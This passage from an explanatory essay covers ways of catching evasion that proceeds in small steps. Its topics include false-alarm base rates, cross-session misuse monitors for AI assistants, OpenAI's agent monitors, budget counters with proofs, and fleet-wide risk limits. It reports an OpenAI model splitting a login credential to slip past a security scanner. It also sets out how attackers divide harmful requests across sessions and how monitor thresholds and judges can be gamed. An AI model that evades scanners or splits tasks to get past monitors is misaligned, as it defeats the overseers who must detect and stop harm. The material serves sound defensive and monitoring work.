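The designer has to decide in advance how large a change to look for, so a patient attacker can evade the test by keeping the change small enough. In a test designed for a change of 0.1 standard deviations, an event x standard deviations above normal adds 0.1x − 0.005 to C. If the attacker keeps the change below 0.05, C tends to fall, and any alarm will be due to chance. Running several tests designed for different changes helps, but it produces more false alarms.

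All these figures also assume that the detector has an accurate baseline for each person. If some honest employees average 0.1 above the norm because they work on larger projects, 10,000 more events will only strengthen the evidence that they are above it. Someone has to look at what they copied to find out why.

### Rare attackers and false alarms

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if attackers are rare. Suppose one of a service's 100,000 users is an attacker, and the detector always catches attackers but also flags 0.1% of honest users. It raises one true alarm and about 100 false ones. A person who considers only that the detector clears 99.9% of honest users may wrongly conclude that anyone it flags is almost certainly an attacker. Statisticians call this mistake the *base-rate fallacy*.

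Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* works through a similar case, a small computer installation with two intrusions among 100,000 events a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms would be real. The rate would have to fall to about 0.001% for two thirds of alarms to be real. The paper cites studies of plant operators suggesting that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false, though nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security.

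Longer records can reduce false alarms caused by random noise. In the example with δ at 0.1, if the system must still catch 99% of attacks, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.001% only doubles the number of events needed, to about 4,340. But longer records don't help with honest people whose work is unusual. Those people will keep triggering the alarm, and a second or third alarm about the same person adds little evidence.

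The harm from false alarms also depends on the response to them. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is costly while ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and it proposes waiting-time policies for responding. A hundred false alarms for every attacker do little damage if each only starts another automatic check, but if each closes an account, 100 honest customers lose theirs. Similarly, many owners of legal businesses lost their money when US agents relied on patterns of deposits.

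A mild limit can also reduce the damage while a detector gathers evidence. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) combined sequential testing with a limit on how fast a machine may open new connections, because an unchecked worm can infect most vulnerable machines within minutes. The limit restrains fast worms, while the test has more time to detect slow ones.

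### An inventory for each AI user

Someone can also split a harmful request to an AI system across separate conversations. A monitor that starts afresh with each conversation has the same problem as a detector that inspects single packets. The parts also have no common unit, so they can't be added up.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes keeping an inventory, for each user, of the attack components the assistant has supplied. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads only the assistant's outputs, ignoring the user's stated reasons, and marks which components those outputs supplied. The monitor adds any new ones to the inventory and flags the user when the inventory contains a set fraction of what some attack needs. Harmless sessions and repeated sessions add nothing.

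The test covered 336 scenarios. *Recall* is the share of attacks a monitor catches, and *precision* is the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Monitor | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Each session judged alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages, judged together | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet's inventory | 75.0% | About 95% |

Magnet's precision can be calculated from its recall and its F1 score of 84.0%, which combines precision and recall. The percentages are consistent with a test of 168 attacks and 168 harmless histories, in which Magnet caught 126 attacks, the 20-message monitor 121 and the single-session monitor 75. Remembering earlier sessions therefore clearly helps, but Magnet's inventory caught only five more attacks than the short list of messages, too few to settle which is better. When Isak and Dressman filled histories with many copies of one session,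 Magnet's recall stayed between 62% and 73%, while the 20-message monitor's fell from 59% to 43% at the highest level of repetition. This is some evidence for the inventory, although the 20-message monitor did better at one of the intermediate levels.

The 95% precision depends on half the test histories being attacks. The same figures imply six false alarms among the 168 harmless histories, or 3.6%. With one attacker among 100,000 users, that rate would produce about 3,600 false alarms, and Magnet would have a three-in-four chance of catching the attacker. Six cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and some of the harmless histories were failed attacks, which are probably harder to recognize as harmless than ordinary conversations. Even so, a service couldn't close accounts based on this monitor alone.

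Entries in the inventory never expire, so honest users may slowly fill it. Suppose an attack requires three components, and an honest user has a 1% chance each month of producing each one for an innocent reason. The chance of having produced all three is one in a million after a month, about 0.15% after a year and about 9% after five years. A web developer might produce all three much sooner. Letting old entries expire would protect these users but also help patient attackers.

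The study also covered only two kinds of harm, phishing and making an incendiary weapon, and assumed an attacker who keeps to one user account and doesn't adapt to the monitor. Magnet's list of components is fixed, so it can detect only attacks that experts have already broken down, just as signature detectors find only known attacks. Isak and Dressman acknowledge these limits and suggest linking accounts through payment details or device records.

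### When the monitor raises its flag

A monitor can recognise that a task is harmful but flag it too early or too late. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, including 1,164 in which a user had divided a harmful task into steps. They marked a *harm window* in each harmful transcript, from when the agent first commits to something harmful until it carries out the overall goal. In the transcripts of divided tasks, the window was typically ten messages long. A monitor got credit only if its first flag fell inside the window.

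The monitors did well on the usual measures. One that read the whole conversation but rated only the agent's actions scored a harmful transcript higher than a harmless one about 95% of the time. Most monitors flagged between 78% and 96% of the harmful transcripts when false alarms were held to 10%. But the monitors that rated actions placed their first flag inside the window only 33% to 50% of the time. Nearly all the misplaced flags came too early, often at a preparatory step that did no direct harm.

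Whether an early flag is a mistake depends on how the service responds to it. A few messages' warning is useful if the service watches the conversation more closely, but if it ends the conversation, it has stopped someone who has so far received nothing harmful. The benchmark counts every early flag as a failure, which seems too strict for a service with milder responses. When Pramod and colleagues also accepted flags raised up to four messages before the window, scores for the five monitors they show rose by 14 to 27 percentage points.

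The results on refusals are harder to excuse. In altered versions of the transcripts, the agent refused the first harmful step, so no harm followed. Monitors that rated actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these on most models. The monitors seem to have reacted partly to how the conversation sounded, even though their instructions were to judge what the agent did.

One AI model wrote the agents' responses and simulated their tools in the divided tasks, and other models marked where the harm windows in those tasks began. Two of these other models chose the same message in 67.5% of the 40 transcripts checked, so the timing scores are rough. The scores may also be somewhat generous because the researchers set the alarm levels on the same data they used for scoring.

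Giving a monitor more history may not be enough. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors that only received more of the history missed the task, but one that tracked suspicious signs as they accumulated caught it.

### What OpenAI reports about its own monitors

At least one large AI company has moved from checking single actions to checking sequences of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work unaided for long periods. During limited internal use, the model split a login credential into pieces so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it, and wrote in its notes that this was the purpose. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user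 has looked at it.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and that the ones they missed were of low severity. It gives no rates, and the model did not always attempt the same thing again in the replay, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the monitor. The company also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions.

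SecurityBrief New Zealand reports on another OpenAI monitor, which reviews the company's internal coding agents after they act. In five months it covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests by staff, and none of the highest severity. That is about seven alerts a day, which shows that a monitor can run at very large scale and still raise few enough alerts for people to investigate.

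It is much harder to know what this monitor missed. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every case employees had reported separately, but employees are most likely to notice obvious misbehaviour, and a slow attack is designed not to look obvious. A better check would be to hide slow, harmless imitations of attacks in ordinary traffic and count how many the monitor finds. Some would need to be spread over several sessions, because a monitor that follows each session separately can't add up work divided among sessions, as OpenAI's agents divided theirs in the attack on Hugging Face.

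## Which of these rules can be written as a formal AI specification

The detectors in the previous section have to estimate whether a series of acts is an attack, so they sometimes flag innocent people and miss real attackers. When a limit applies to a total, a program can add up the acts, and engineers can sometimes prove that the total will never exceed the limit.

### A withdrawal limit as a formula

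Temporal logics are formal languages for describing sequences of events. The simplest ones treat every event as either true or false at each moment. They can state that no payment may happen without an earlier approval, but they can't add up payments, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for information integrity. An engineer can sometimes get round this by listing every possible total. A lifetime limit of 250 dollars, counted in whole dollars, needs 252 states, one for each total from 0 to 250 and one for "over the limit". A rolling window needs far more, because each state must also record when each payment will leave the window.

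Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, added sums, counts and averages to a richer logic. Their first example is a rule against fraud, under which a user must not withdraw more than $10,000 from a credit card account within 31 days:

□ ∀u. ∀s. [SUMₐ a. ◆[0,31) withdraw(u, a)](s; u) → s ≤ 10,000

| Part | Meaning | In the general aggregation rule |
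|---|---|---|
| withdraw(u, a) | A log entry: user u withdrew the amount a | Kind of act, K |
| ◆[0,31) | At some time between now and 30 days ago | Lookback window, W |
| SUMₐ a … (s; u) | Add up the amounts, with a separate total s for each user u | Accountable actor, A |
| → s ≤ 10,000 | That total must not exceed 10,000 | Threshold, T |
| □ ∀u. ∀s. | At every moment, for every user and every total | |

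The formula can undercount withdrawals because it collects pairs of a user and an amount, and the logic treats two identical pairs as one. In an example from Basin and colleagues, Bob withdraws 9 and 3 on day 5 and another 3 on day 8, and the formula gives a total of 12 instead of 15. If a customer withdrew exactly $9,000 every day for 31 days, the total would be $9,000 instead of $279,000, so the limit would fail even if a program enforced the formula perfectly. The version that Basin and colleagues tested also includes the time of each withdrawal, which keeps equal withdrawals at different times separate. Equal withdrawals with the same recorded time still merge unless each has its own identifying number.

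Software for processing events offers much the same choice of windows as the law. *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (Hallé, 2017) describes windows that slide forward, which correspond to rolling counts, windows that never overlap, which correspond to calendar counts, and totals that run from the start of the record, which correspond to lifetime counts.

Basin and colleagues built their logic into MonPoly, a program that reads a log and reports violations. They tested it on artificial logs in which 500 users each made about five withdrawals a day. On an ordinary desktop computer, checking the $10,000 limit took 9 seconds for 400 days of withdrawals and 48 seconds for 2,000 days, or roughly 100,000 withdrawals a second. It used less than 50 megabytes of memory however long the log was.

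PostgreSQL, a general database, took 1,650 seconds on the longer log. STREAM, which was built for continuous data, took 14 seconds but failed on two of the six fraud rules in the test. MonPoly's slowest rule, which limits the number of unusually large withdrawals, took 395 seconds with only 100 users. Even that is fast enough for most purposes, so computing time is not the main obstacle to writing counting rules as specifications.

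### Translating the legal rules

Most of the legal counting rules fit the same pattern, as long as somebody records the right facts first:

| Rule | What a program would compute | What someone must record first |
|---|---|---|
| US cash reports | Cash in and cash out for each customer and business day | Whom each deposit is for |
| EU public contracts | Estimated value of one type of purchase over 12 months | An honest estimate, and which purchases are of one type |
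| Australian mergers | Revenue of similar businesses bought within three years | Each business's revenue, and which businesses are similar |
| The 5% line for share stakes | Shares held by each group | Who is acting together |
| Binding-commitment test in tax law | Whether the parties had to take the later steps | Every contract between them |
| Structuring offence, end-result test, GAARs | Nothing, until someone has judged the purpose | The purpose |

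In several of these rows, the vague part of the rule is now in the log's labels instead of the formula. For example, someone still has to decide whether a dental clinic and an orthodontist are similar businesses, but they can do so once, before the program runs, and an auditor can check the decision.

Two other answers to stepwise evasion are easier to write as formal specifications. A charge that applies from the first dollar can be calculated by multiplying the amount by the rate. A commitment to resist small steps can be written as a program that blocks any act that would cross the line, whether or not that act alone would be worth resisting. However, the strength of that commitment depends on who can turn the program off.

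### A budget with a proof

Suppose an AI agent starts with a budget of 100 units. Before each act, a counter checks whether enough units remain for it. If so, the agent may act and the counter subtracts the units the act uses. If not, the counter blocks the act and nothing changes.

| Act | Cost | Verdict | Spent so far | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Allowed | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 35 | Allowed | 75 | 25 |
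| 3 | 30 | Blocked | 75 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | Allowed | 100 | 0 |

We can prove that the agent never spends more than 100, however many acts it attempts. The proof shows that after every act, the amounts spent and remaining add up to 100 and the remaining amount is not negative.

Both statements hold at the start, when the agent has spent 0 and has 100 left. Suppose they hold before some act with cost c. If the counter blocks the act, neither amount changes, so both still hold. If it allows the act, the amount spent rises by c and the remaining amount falls by c, so they still add up to 100. The remaining amount also can't become negative, because the counter allows an act only if its cost is no more than the remaining amount. By induction, both statements hold after any number of acts, so the total spent is at most 100.

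The counter thus turns a limit on the total into a check on each act, which needs only one number from the past.

A monitor can also enforce a budget. *VIGIL* (2026), which describes a monitor for AI agents, cites a result by the computer scientist Fred Schneider that a monitor watching a program run can enforce only *safety properties*. These rules require that something bad never happens, so any violation occurs at a definite step, where the monitor can stop the program. A monitor can't enforce a rule that every customer must eventually get a refund, because it can't be sure at any step that the refund will never come.

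### What the proof assumes

The proof is about numbers in a counter, so it limits real harm only if the counter records every act. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a tool that checks an agent's proposed actions against written rules and the history of events that led to them. Its guarantee requires that the tool intercept each action before it takes effect and that the recorded facts be accurate. The guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the policy itself permits.

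The counter must also process requests one at a time and subtract the amount requested before each act begins. Otherwise, if 30 units remain and two copies of an agent each ask to use 30 at the same moment, both requests may be approved against the same 30 units, exceeding the limit by 30.

Sometimes nobody knows how much of a limit an act will use until it is done. The rules in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) have a similar restriction, since they can refer to the results of earlier steps but not to the result of the current one. A counter can reserve the most the act could use and release the unused part afterwards, as a hotel does when it holds an amount on a guest's card. If no maximum is known, the counter can't safely allow the act.

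The counter must know who is acting as well, since an operator who can pass for ten customers gets ten budgets.

The cost function is the hardest part, and some errors in it matter much more than others. If every recorded cost is 10% below the real harm, a budget of 100 allows about 111 units of harm, and a designer can correct for this by setting a lower budget. But if the counter rounds costs to the nearest whole unit, acts that each do 0.4 units of harm are recorded as zero, and 10,000 of them do 4,000 units of harm without using any of the budget. Australia's merger rule has the same weakness, because it ignores earlier acquisitions below A$2 million. The counter should therefore round up.

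Even if the harm of each act is measured exactly, the sum is too low when the acts are worse in combination, like copying a customer list and then emailing a stranger. A rule about the combination works better in such cases. FORGE's main example is a rule that blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both confidential data and text from an untrusted source.

### What agents' logs record

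The logs that researchers use to test AI agents often lack the data that such rules need. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran MonPoly on recorded runs from the AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge collections. None of the collections contained real timestamps, so the researchers wrote their own short logs to test rules with a time window. One rule flagged the third action on a device within six hours and correctly ignored actions that were further apart.

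Approvals were almost as rare, appearing in none of 6,899 AgentDojo runs, 6 of 483 STAC attacks and 2 of 571 R-Judge records. Without approvals, a rule against unapproved risky acts flags every risky act. Five rules of this kind caught 70% of the successful AgentDojo attacks but also flagged 29% of the harmless runs.

False alarms fell when the log contained more information. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced a rule that flagged any transfer with one that flagged only transfers to people absent from the earlier account data. Harmless runs flagged fell from 11 of 25 to 6 of 25, but the share of attacks caught also fell, from 79% to 70%. The monitor also needs a way to distinguish trustworthy entries from others, because some of what an agent reads comes from outsiders.

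Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve facts about every event, including the time, the actor, the recipient, any approval, and the state of the system before and after. Most of these would be easy to record when the agent uses a tool, but an approval can be recorded only if someone had a chance to give it. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so no one has that chance.

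### Enforcing rules on groups of agents

*Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses MonPoly to enforce privacy rules on groups of AI agents. The agents must write messages in a fixed format, with labelled fields such as "phone number". Before a message reaches anyone, or an agent uses a tool, the system adds the proposed act to the record, and MonPoly checks whether the longer record would break a rule. If it would, the system blocks the act, hides some of the fields or logs a warning.

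In one test, a group of agents found hospital patients who needed screening and wrote to them. One rule kept patients' details away from agents that didn't need them. Another allowed messages only within an hour of a database search, so that nobody used outdated records. Across the hospital task and a travel-booking task, the agents broke information-sharing rules in 75% to 100% of runs without the system and in none with it. They still completed all their tasks, and the checks added about 5% to the running time.

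The tests were small, with 20 queries for each task, and none of the rules involved a sum. But MonPoly can compute sums, so a shared spending limit should work in the same way. The system would need one change for long tasks, because it rereads the whole record whenever a rule depends on the past. If an agent took 100,000 steps, the system would read about five billion entries in total, whereas a running counter would need only 100,000 updates.

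A language model can help write the formulas. Cui and colleagues had a model translate two privacy rules ten times each, and all 20 formulas caught the violations in the test. One formula would also have blocked legitimate work, because the model left out the quotation marks around an agent's name. Testing a formula on permitted acts as well as forbidden ones finds this kind of mistake.

### What happens to a count when the rule changes

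A monitor usually discards old events once it no longer needs them to check its current rule. This saves memory and protects privacy, but if the rule changes while the system is running, the new rule may depend on events already discarded. *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider, 2026) examines when a monitor's stored information is enough to continue under a new rule. If the law shortens a deadline for notifying users from 30 days to 15, the monitor can adapt, because it already tracks how long each user has waited. A monitor whose old rule permitted everything has stored nothing, so it can't switch to a stricter rule without a separate log of past events.

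Their results cover temporal logic without sums, but counts raise the same problem. Suppose a monitor keeps 30 days of withdrawals. If the window shrinks to 15 days, the monitor can ignore the older half, but if it grows to 60 days, the monitor has no record of the earlier 30 days. Someone who withdrew $10,000 40 days ago then seems to have withdrawn nothing. The monitor could treat everyone as having used up the limit in the missing period, but it would then block all customers for up to 30 days.

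A budget counter stores even less, only the total spent so far. That total still works if the budget is lowered, but it can't be converted to a new cost function, because a total of 60 doesn't show which acts produced it. A company that expects to change how it measures harm should therefore keep the full log of acts somewhere secure.

### Impact measured at each step or from the start

An impact penalty is another way to discourage an AI system from causing side effects, and its designer has to decide what to compare the new situation with. Suppose a robot takes a litre of water a day from a pond that starts with 100 litres and loses half a litre a day to evaporation. After 40 days the pond holds 40 litres.

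| Comparison | Robot's impact on day 40 |
|---|---|
| With doing nothing that day | 1 litre |
| With the pond on the first day | 60 litres |
| With never having acted | 40 litres |

If the designer forbids any impact above 5 litres but resets the baseline each day, the robot can empty the pond without ever triggering the limit, because each new baseline already includes the earlier damage.

Comparing the pond with its state on the first day detects the robot's stepwise evasion, but also counts evaporation against the robot. The robot would then have a reason to prevent natural changes, for instance by covering the pond.

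The third comparison isolates the robot's contribution, but it requires a prediction of how the pond would have changed over 40 days without the robot. It can also reward a system for undoing its own good work. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind illustrated this in 2018 with an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so once the agent has its reward, it can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

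Attainable utility preservation, the penalty described earlier, avoids this by comparing each act with doing nothing at that step. Designers can still limit the total by adding up the daily impacts. Forty impacts of one litre make 40 litres, and a budget of 20 litres would have stopped the robot on the twentieth day. The budget has to be a firm limit, because a system will incur a penalty whenever the reward is larger.

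Adding up daily impacts can make the total too high or too low. A robot that takes out a litre and pours it back every day gets a total of 80 litres after 40 days, although it hasn't changed the pond. A robot that loosens the pond's plug may get almost no penalty, because the water has hardly fallen by that evening. The leak isn't counted on later days either, since the plug would still be loose if the robot did nothing. To count it, the designer must predict the later effects of each act, so even the daily comparison needs a good model of the future.

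### Why purpose is hard to log

Tests of purpose are hard to formalize for a more basic reason. The office manager who bought chairs on Monday and again on Thursday would have the same two orders in her log whether she had split one purchase or learned of new staff in between. A program that sees only the orders must treat both cases the same way, so any formula will get one of them wrong.

A program might be able to distinguish the two cases if the log held more information, such as a message about the new staff. Australia's general anti-avoidance rule is a little like this, since judges infer purpose from a list of observable matters. But a program can use only the fields its designers chose, while a court can also consider facts nobody thought to list. The evader also knows which fields the program uses, so she can fake the evidence by sending herself a message about new staff.

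Reasonableness is difficult in another way, because people may disagree about it, as the Canadian judges did in *Deans Knight*, even when the log contains every relevant fact. Kekatos and colleagues found a similar difficulty with harms that depend on the meaning of a text, such as bad advice. In the R-Judge collection, where most of the unsafe records involve such harms, their formal rules flagged 24% of the unsafe records and 16% of the safe ones, which is not much better than chance.

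AI agents offer evidence of purpose that people don't, because many write out their reasoning. OpenAI's long-horizon model, for example, recorded in its notes that it had split a credential to get past a scanner. But an agent might not record its purpose so openly, especially if it has learned in training that such notes are penalized.

Investigators can also rerun an agent from the same starting point with a later step blocked. This tests whether the first step would have been pointless without the later one, a question tax courts sometimes ask but usually have to answer by guessing. If an agent copies the customer list in 90% of runs when it can email outsiders, but in only 5% when it can't, the copying is almost certainly connected with the email. This would be good evidence of how the agent behaves, but it is a statistical estimate and takes too long to get before every act. It would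 also mislead investigators if the agent noticed the test and acted differently.

### Learned judges and written principles

Designers can instead use a language model to judge whether a series of acts looks like an attempt to evade a limit. Unlike a formula, the model can read messages, recognise unusual methods and apply words like "reasonable". But its judgments are estimates, and turning them into decisions can create a new threshold. If the system blocks any act that the model scores above 80 out of 100, an agent can take five acts that each score 79.

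One remedy is to cap the total of the scores. Suppose the judge gives the probability that each act will cause serious harm, given everything that has happened so far. If those probabilities are accurate and the system never lets their total exceed 1%, the chance that any of the acts causes serious harm is at most 1%. This is a theorem, but nobody can prove that a language model's probabilities are accurate.

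Written principles can guide both the judge and the model that is acting. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, which sets out the values and behaviour it wants from them. Shany notes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that many parts offer broad principles rather than clear-cut rules, though the document also contains hard constraints and ranks its priorities. This combination of broad principles and hard constraints resembles a tax code backed by a general anti-avoidance rule.

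The constitution asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the response that works best across all of them. The same exercise is useful when someone splits a task across several requests, but only if the model can see the earlier ones. If four harmless-looking answers together explain how to make a weapon, the model can consider what would happen if everyone who might ask for all four received them.

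OpenAI's Model Spec, a comparable document, treats divided tasks according to the user's intent. Its February 2025 version let a model refuse to help with steps towards a broader harmful goal if the user had openly revealed that goal, but warned against assuming bad intent without enough evidence. This protects honest users but does little against someone who splits a task carefully, since the main reason to split it is to hide the goal.

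Principles of this kind influence a model but do not guarantee that it will comply. Anthropic acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution.

### Incomplete contracts and the loss of proof

Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it doesn't settle what should happen in every situation, and nearly all contracts are incomplete. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argue that the objectives people write for AI systems have the same defect, because designers can't foresee every situation and some of what they care about is hard to measure. A worker hired to move boxes knows not to knock over a vase on the way, even if his contract doesn't mention vases. Law and social norms fill in the missing terms for him, but not for a robot rewarded only for moving boxes.

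On this view, a formal specification needs a backstop that can supply missing terms. The history of Canadian tax law supports the argument, since Canada spent years closing gaps one at a time before it adopted a general standard.

The objection is that nobody can prove what the backstop will do. A verifier can show that an agent never spends more than 100 units, but not that a language model will apply "reasonable" as its designers meant it. If a judge misses 5% of harmful acts, and the misses are independent, an attacker who tries 100 variations has a more than 99% chance of getting at least one through.

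Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI reply that a specification only has to rule out a limited set of serious harms, not capture everything people value, and that it can describe those harms as outcomes. If a verifier can show that a series of acts is very unlikely to leak the customer list, nobody needs to know why the agent copied it.

That reply is strong where engineers can predict the outcome well, as in a chemical plant that must stay below a certain temperature. It is much weaker for an office assistant, because the world model would have to predict what people will do with an email, and someone would have to define a leak precisely enough to exclude the messages a company wants to send.

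Designers can still add a judge as a backstop without losing the proof. In the budget proof, a blocked act changes neither the amount spent nor the amount remaining, so the proof holds even if the judge is bad at deciding which of the acts allowed by the budget to block. A poor judge would stop some useful work and miss some harmful acts, but the total would stay within 100.

FORGE already allows this arrangement, because its policies can call a classifier and a rule that denies an action overrides any rule that allows it. General anti-avoidance rules also work in one direction, letting officials refuse a benefit that the precise rules would grant.

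The proof fails if the judge can also approve acts that exceed the budget. Some systems will need such exceptions, for example when a hospital's purchasing agent has used up its budget and a patient needs a drug that night. The designer can give exceptions a separate budget of, say, 20 units. The same induction then proves that the total never exceeds 120, even if the judge approves every request.

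## Keeping a limit across many episodes, users and deployments

The proof that an agent never spends more than 100 units covers a single counter. If each run of an AI system starts with a new counter and a budget of 100, 100 million runs can spend 10 billion units without any run exceeding its limit.

Guarantees about probability have the same weakness. Suppose a verifier proves that a run causes serious harm with a probability of at most one in a million. A company whose customers start 100 million runs a day must still expect up to

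100,000,000 × 0.000001 = 100

serious failures a day. This average doesn't depend on whether the failures are independent. If copies of one model tend to fail together, the company might see none for 99 days and 10,000 on the hundredth.

To expect only one failure a year, the company would need a failure probability of about one in 36.5 billion per run. Ordinary testing can't confirm a rate that low. After n independent test runs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Confirming a rate of one in a million therefore takes 3 million clean runs, and one in 36.5 billion takes about 110 billion, as many as the customers start in three years.

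### Estimating failures that tests rarely show

Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, warn that public use will bring out failures that developers have almost no chance of seeing in tests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a short test can miss by sending 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. One of these, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they drew one answer to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they drew 10,000.

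Drawing 10,000 answers takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter the model to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the alteration. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each of those is a thousand times as likely as it would be from the original. Each then counts as a thousandth of an answer, and the estimate for the original model is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. The method matched plain repetition with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead sample from the original model and periodically shift their effort to half-written answers that seem more likely to end in the failure.

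Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, go from single requests to whole deployments. They estimate how likely each test request is to produce the bad behaviour, then work out how much worse the worst request becomes as the number of requests grows. In their model, the logarithm of its failure probability shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase. If that factor is three quarters, the forecast looks like this:

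| Number of requests | Failure probability of the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | Test |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 180 (10⁻²·²⁵) | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 49 (10⁻¹·⁶⁹) | Forecast |

When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. They fit the trend to only the ten worst test requests, so a few unusual ones can distort it. They also assume that the public sends the same kinds of request as the testers, but an attacker who adapts to the model doesn't.

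OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to reduce that mismatch by replaying earlier customers' conversations with a new model before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, in a study of GPT-5.4, this method correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 92% of the cases where its rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Outsiders don't have those conversations, but OpenAI also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of chats. In 95% of cases the predicted rate was within a factor of about 11 of the real one. That is accurate enough to distinguish a rate of one in a thousand from one in a million, but not 50 failures a day across a fleet from 200.

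These methods all measure failures in single answers. If someone collects the parts of a forbidden result from ten conversations, each answer may be acceptable by itself, in which case the measured failure rate will be zero.

### Limits that depend on other runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) provides a general framework for limits that involve several runs. A *trace property* is a set of permitted traces, and a system has the property if all its possible traces belong to that set. One forbidden trace is therefore enough to prove a violation. A *hyperproperty* is a set of permitted sets of traces, so whether one trace is acceptable can depend on the others.

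One of their examples is a rule that the mean response time over all runs must not exceed one second. If one run takes 3 seconds and four others take half a second each, the mean is exactly 1 second, which is allowed, but with only one half-second run the mean is 1.75 seconds, which isn't. So nobody can tell from the slow run alone whether the rule is met.

The system can also lower a high average at any time by adding fast runs, so averages are a poor way to limit harm. A company with 100 failures in 10 million runs can halve its failure rate by adding 10 million trivial runs, but 100 failures will still have happened.

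Another of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is closer to stepwise evasion. A system splits a secret into k shares, and anyone who has all k can reconstruct it. The rule is that the system must never output all k shares across all its runs. A user who collects one share per run can break this rule without any single run looking suspicious. Clarkson and Schneider call such a rule *k-safety*, because k runs are always enough to prove a violation and later events can't undo it. They prove that engineers can verify a k-safety rule by treating k copies of the system, running side by side, as one larger system. The larger system quickly becomes hard to check, since three copies of a system with 1,000 possible states have a billion combinations of states.

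*Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) considers how to check such rules while a system is in use. A simple monitor compares each new run twice with every stored run, so the millionth run needs about two million comparisons. The paper's monitor makes fewer comparisons by discarding a stored run when another already imposes the same requirements on future runs.

A system can also stop satisfying a hyperproperty when engineers remove some of its behaviour. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a program that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. If an engineer removes the first two options, the program always outputs the secret, although it does nothing that it couldn't do before. Removing behaviour can't make a system violate a k-safety rule.

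For a limit on a total, engineers can more simply treat the whole fleet as one system with one long trace, to which every run adds its acts. The budget proof then applies again, provided that all the runs draw on the same budget. The operator can divide that budget in advance, giving each of ten data centres 10 of the 100 units, and the total will stay within 100 even if the centres never communicate. But one centre may run out while another has units to spare. The total must also carry over to each new version of the model, or the company could restart the count with every release.

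### How aviation divides up one risk

Aircraft designers have long used a similar allocation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, gives the history of its best-known figure, a probability limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition.

In the 1960s, the British officials who certified Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused about 10% of these, and decided that such accidents should happen less than once in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard on the aircraft proved impractical. They therefore assumed that there were at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

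10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

This division works because the chance of at least one failure is never greater than the sum of the separate chances, even if the failures are related. The landing-gear team can therefore meet its own limit without consulting the engine team. But the total depends on the assumed number of failure conditions. If an aircraft had 300, each exactly at the limit, the total could reach three in 10 million.

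Independence between failures matters more when designers rely on backups. Suppose each of two pumps has a one in 100,000 chance of failing in any hour. If the failures are unrelated, both pumps fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. If one in every 1,000 failures of the first pump comes from a fire that also destroys the second, both fail about once in 100 million hours, which is ten times the limit of once in a billion hours. The FAA therefore recommends separate studies of events that could defeat several systems together, such as a fire, a bird strike or a maintenance error.

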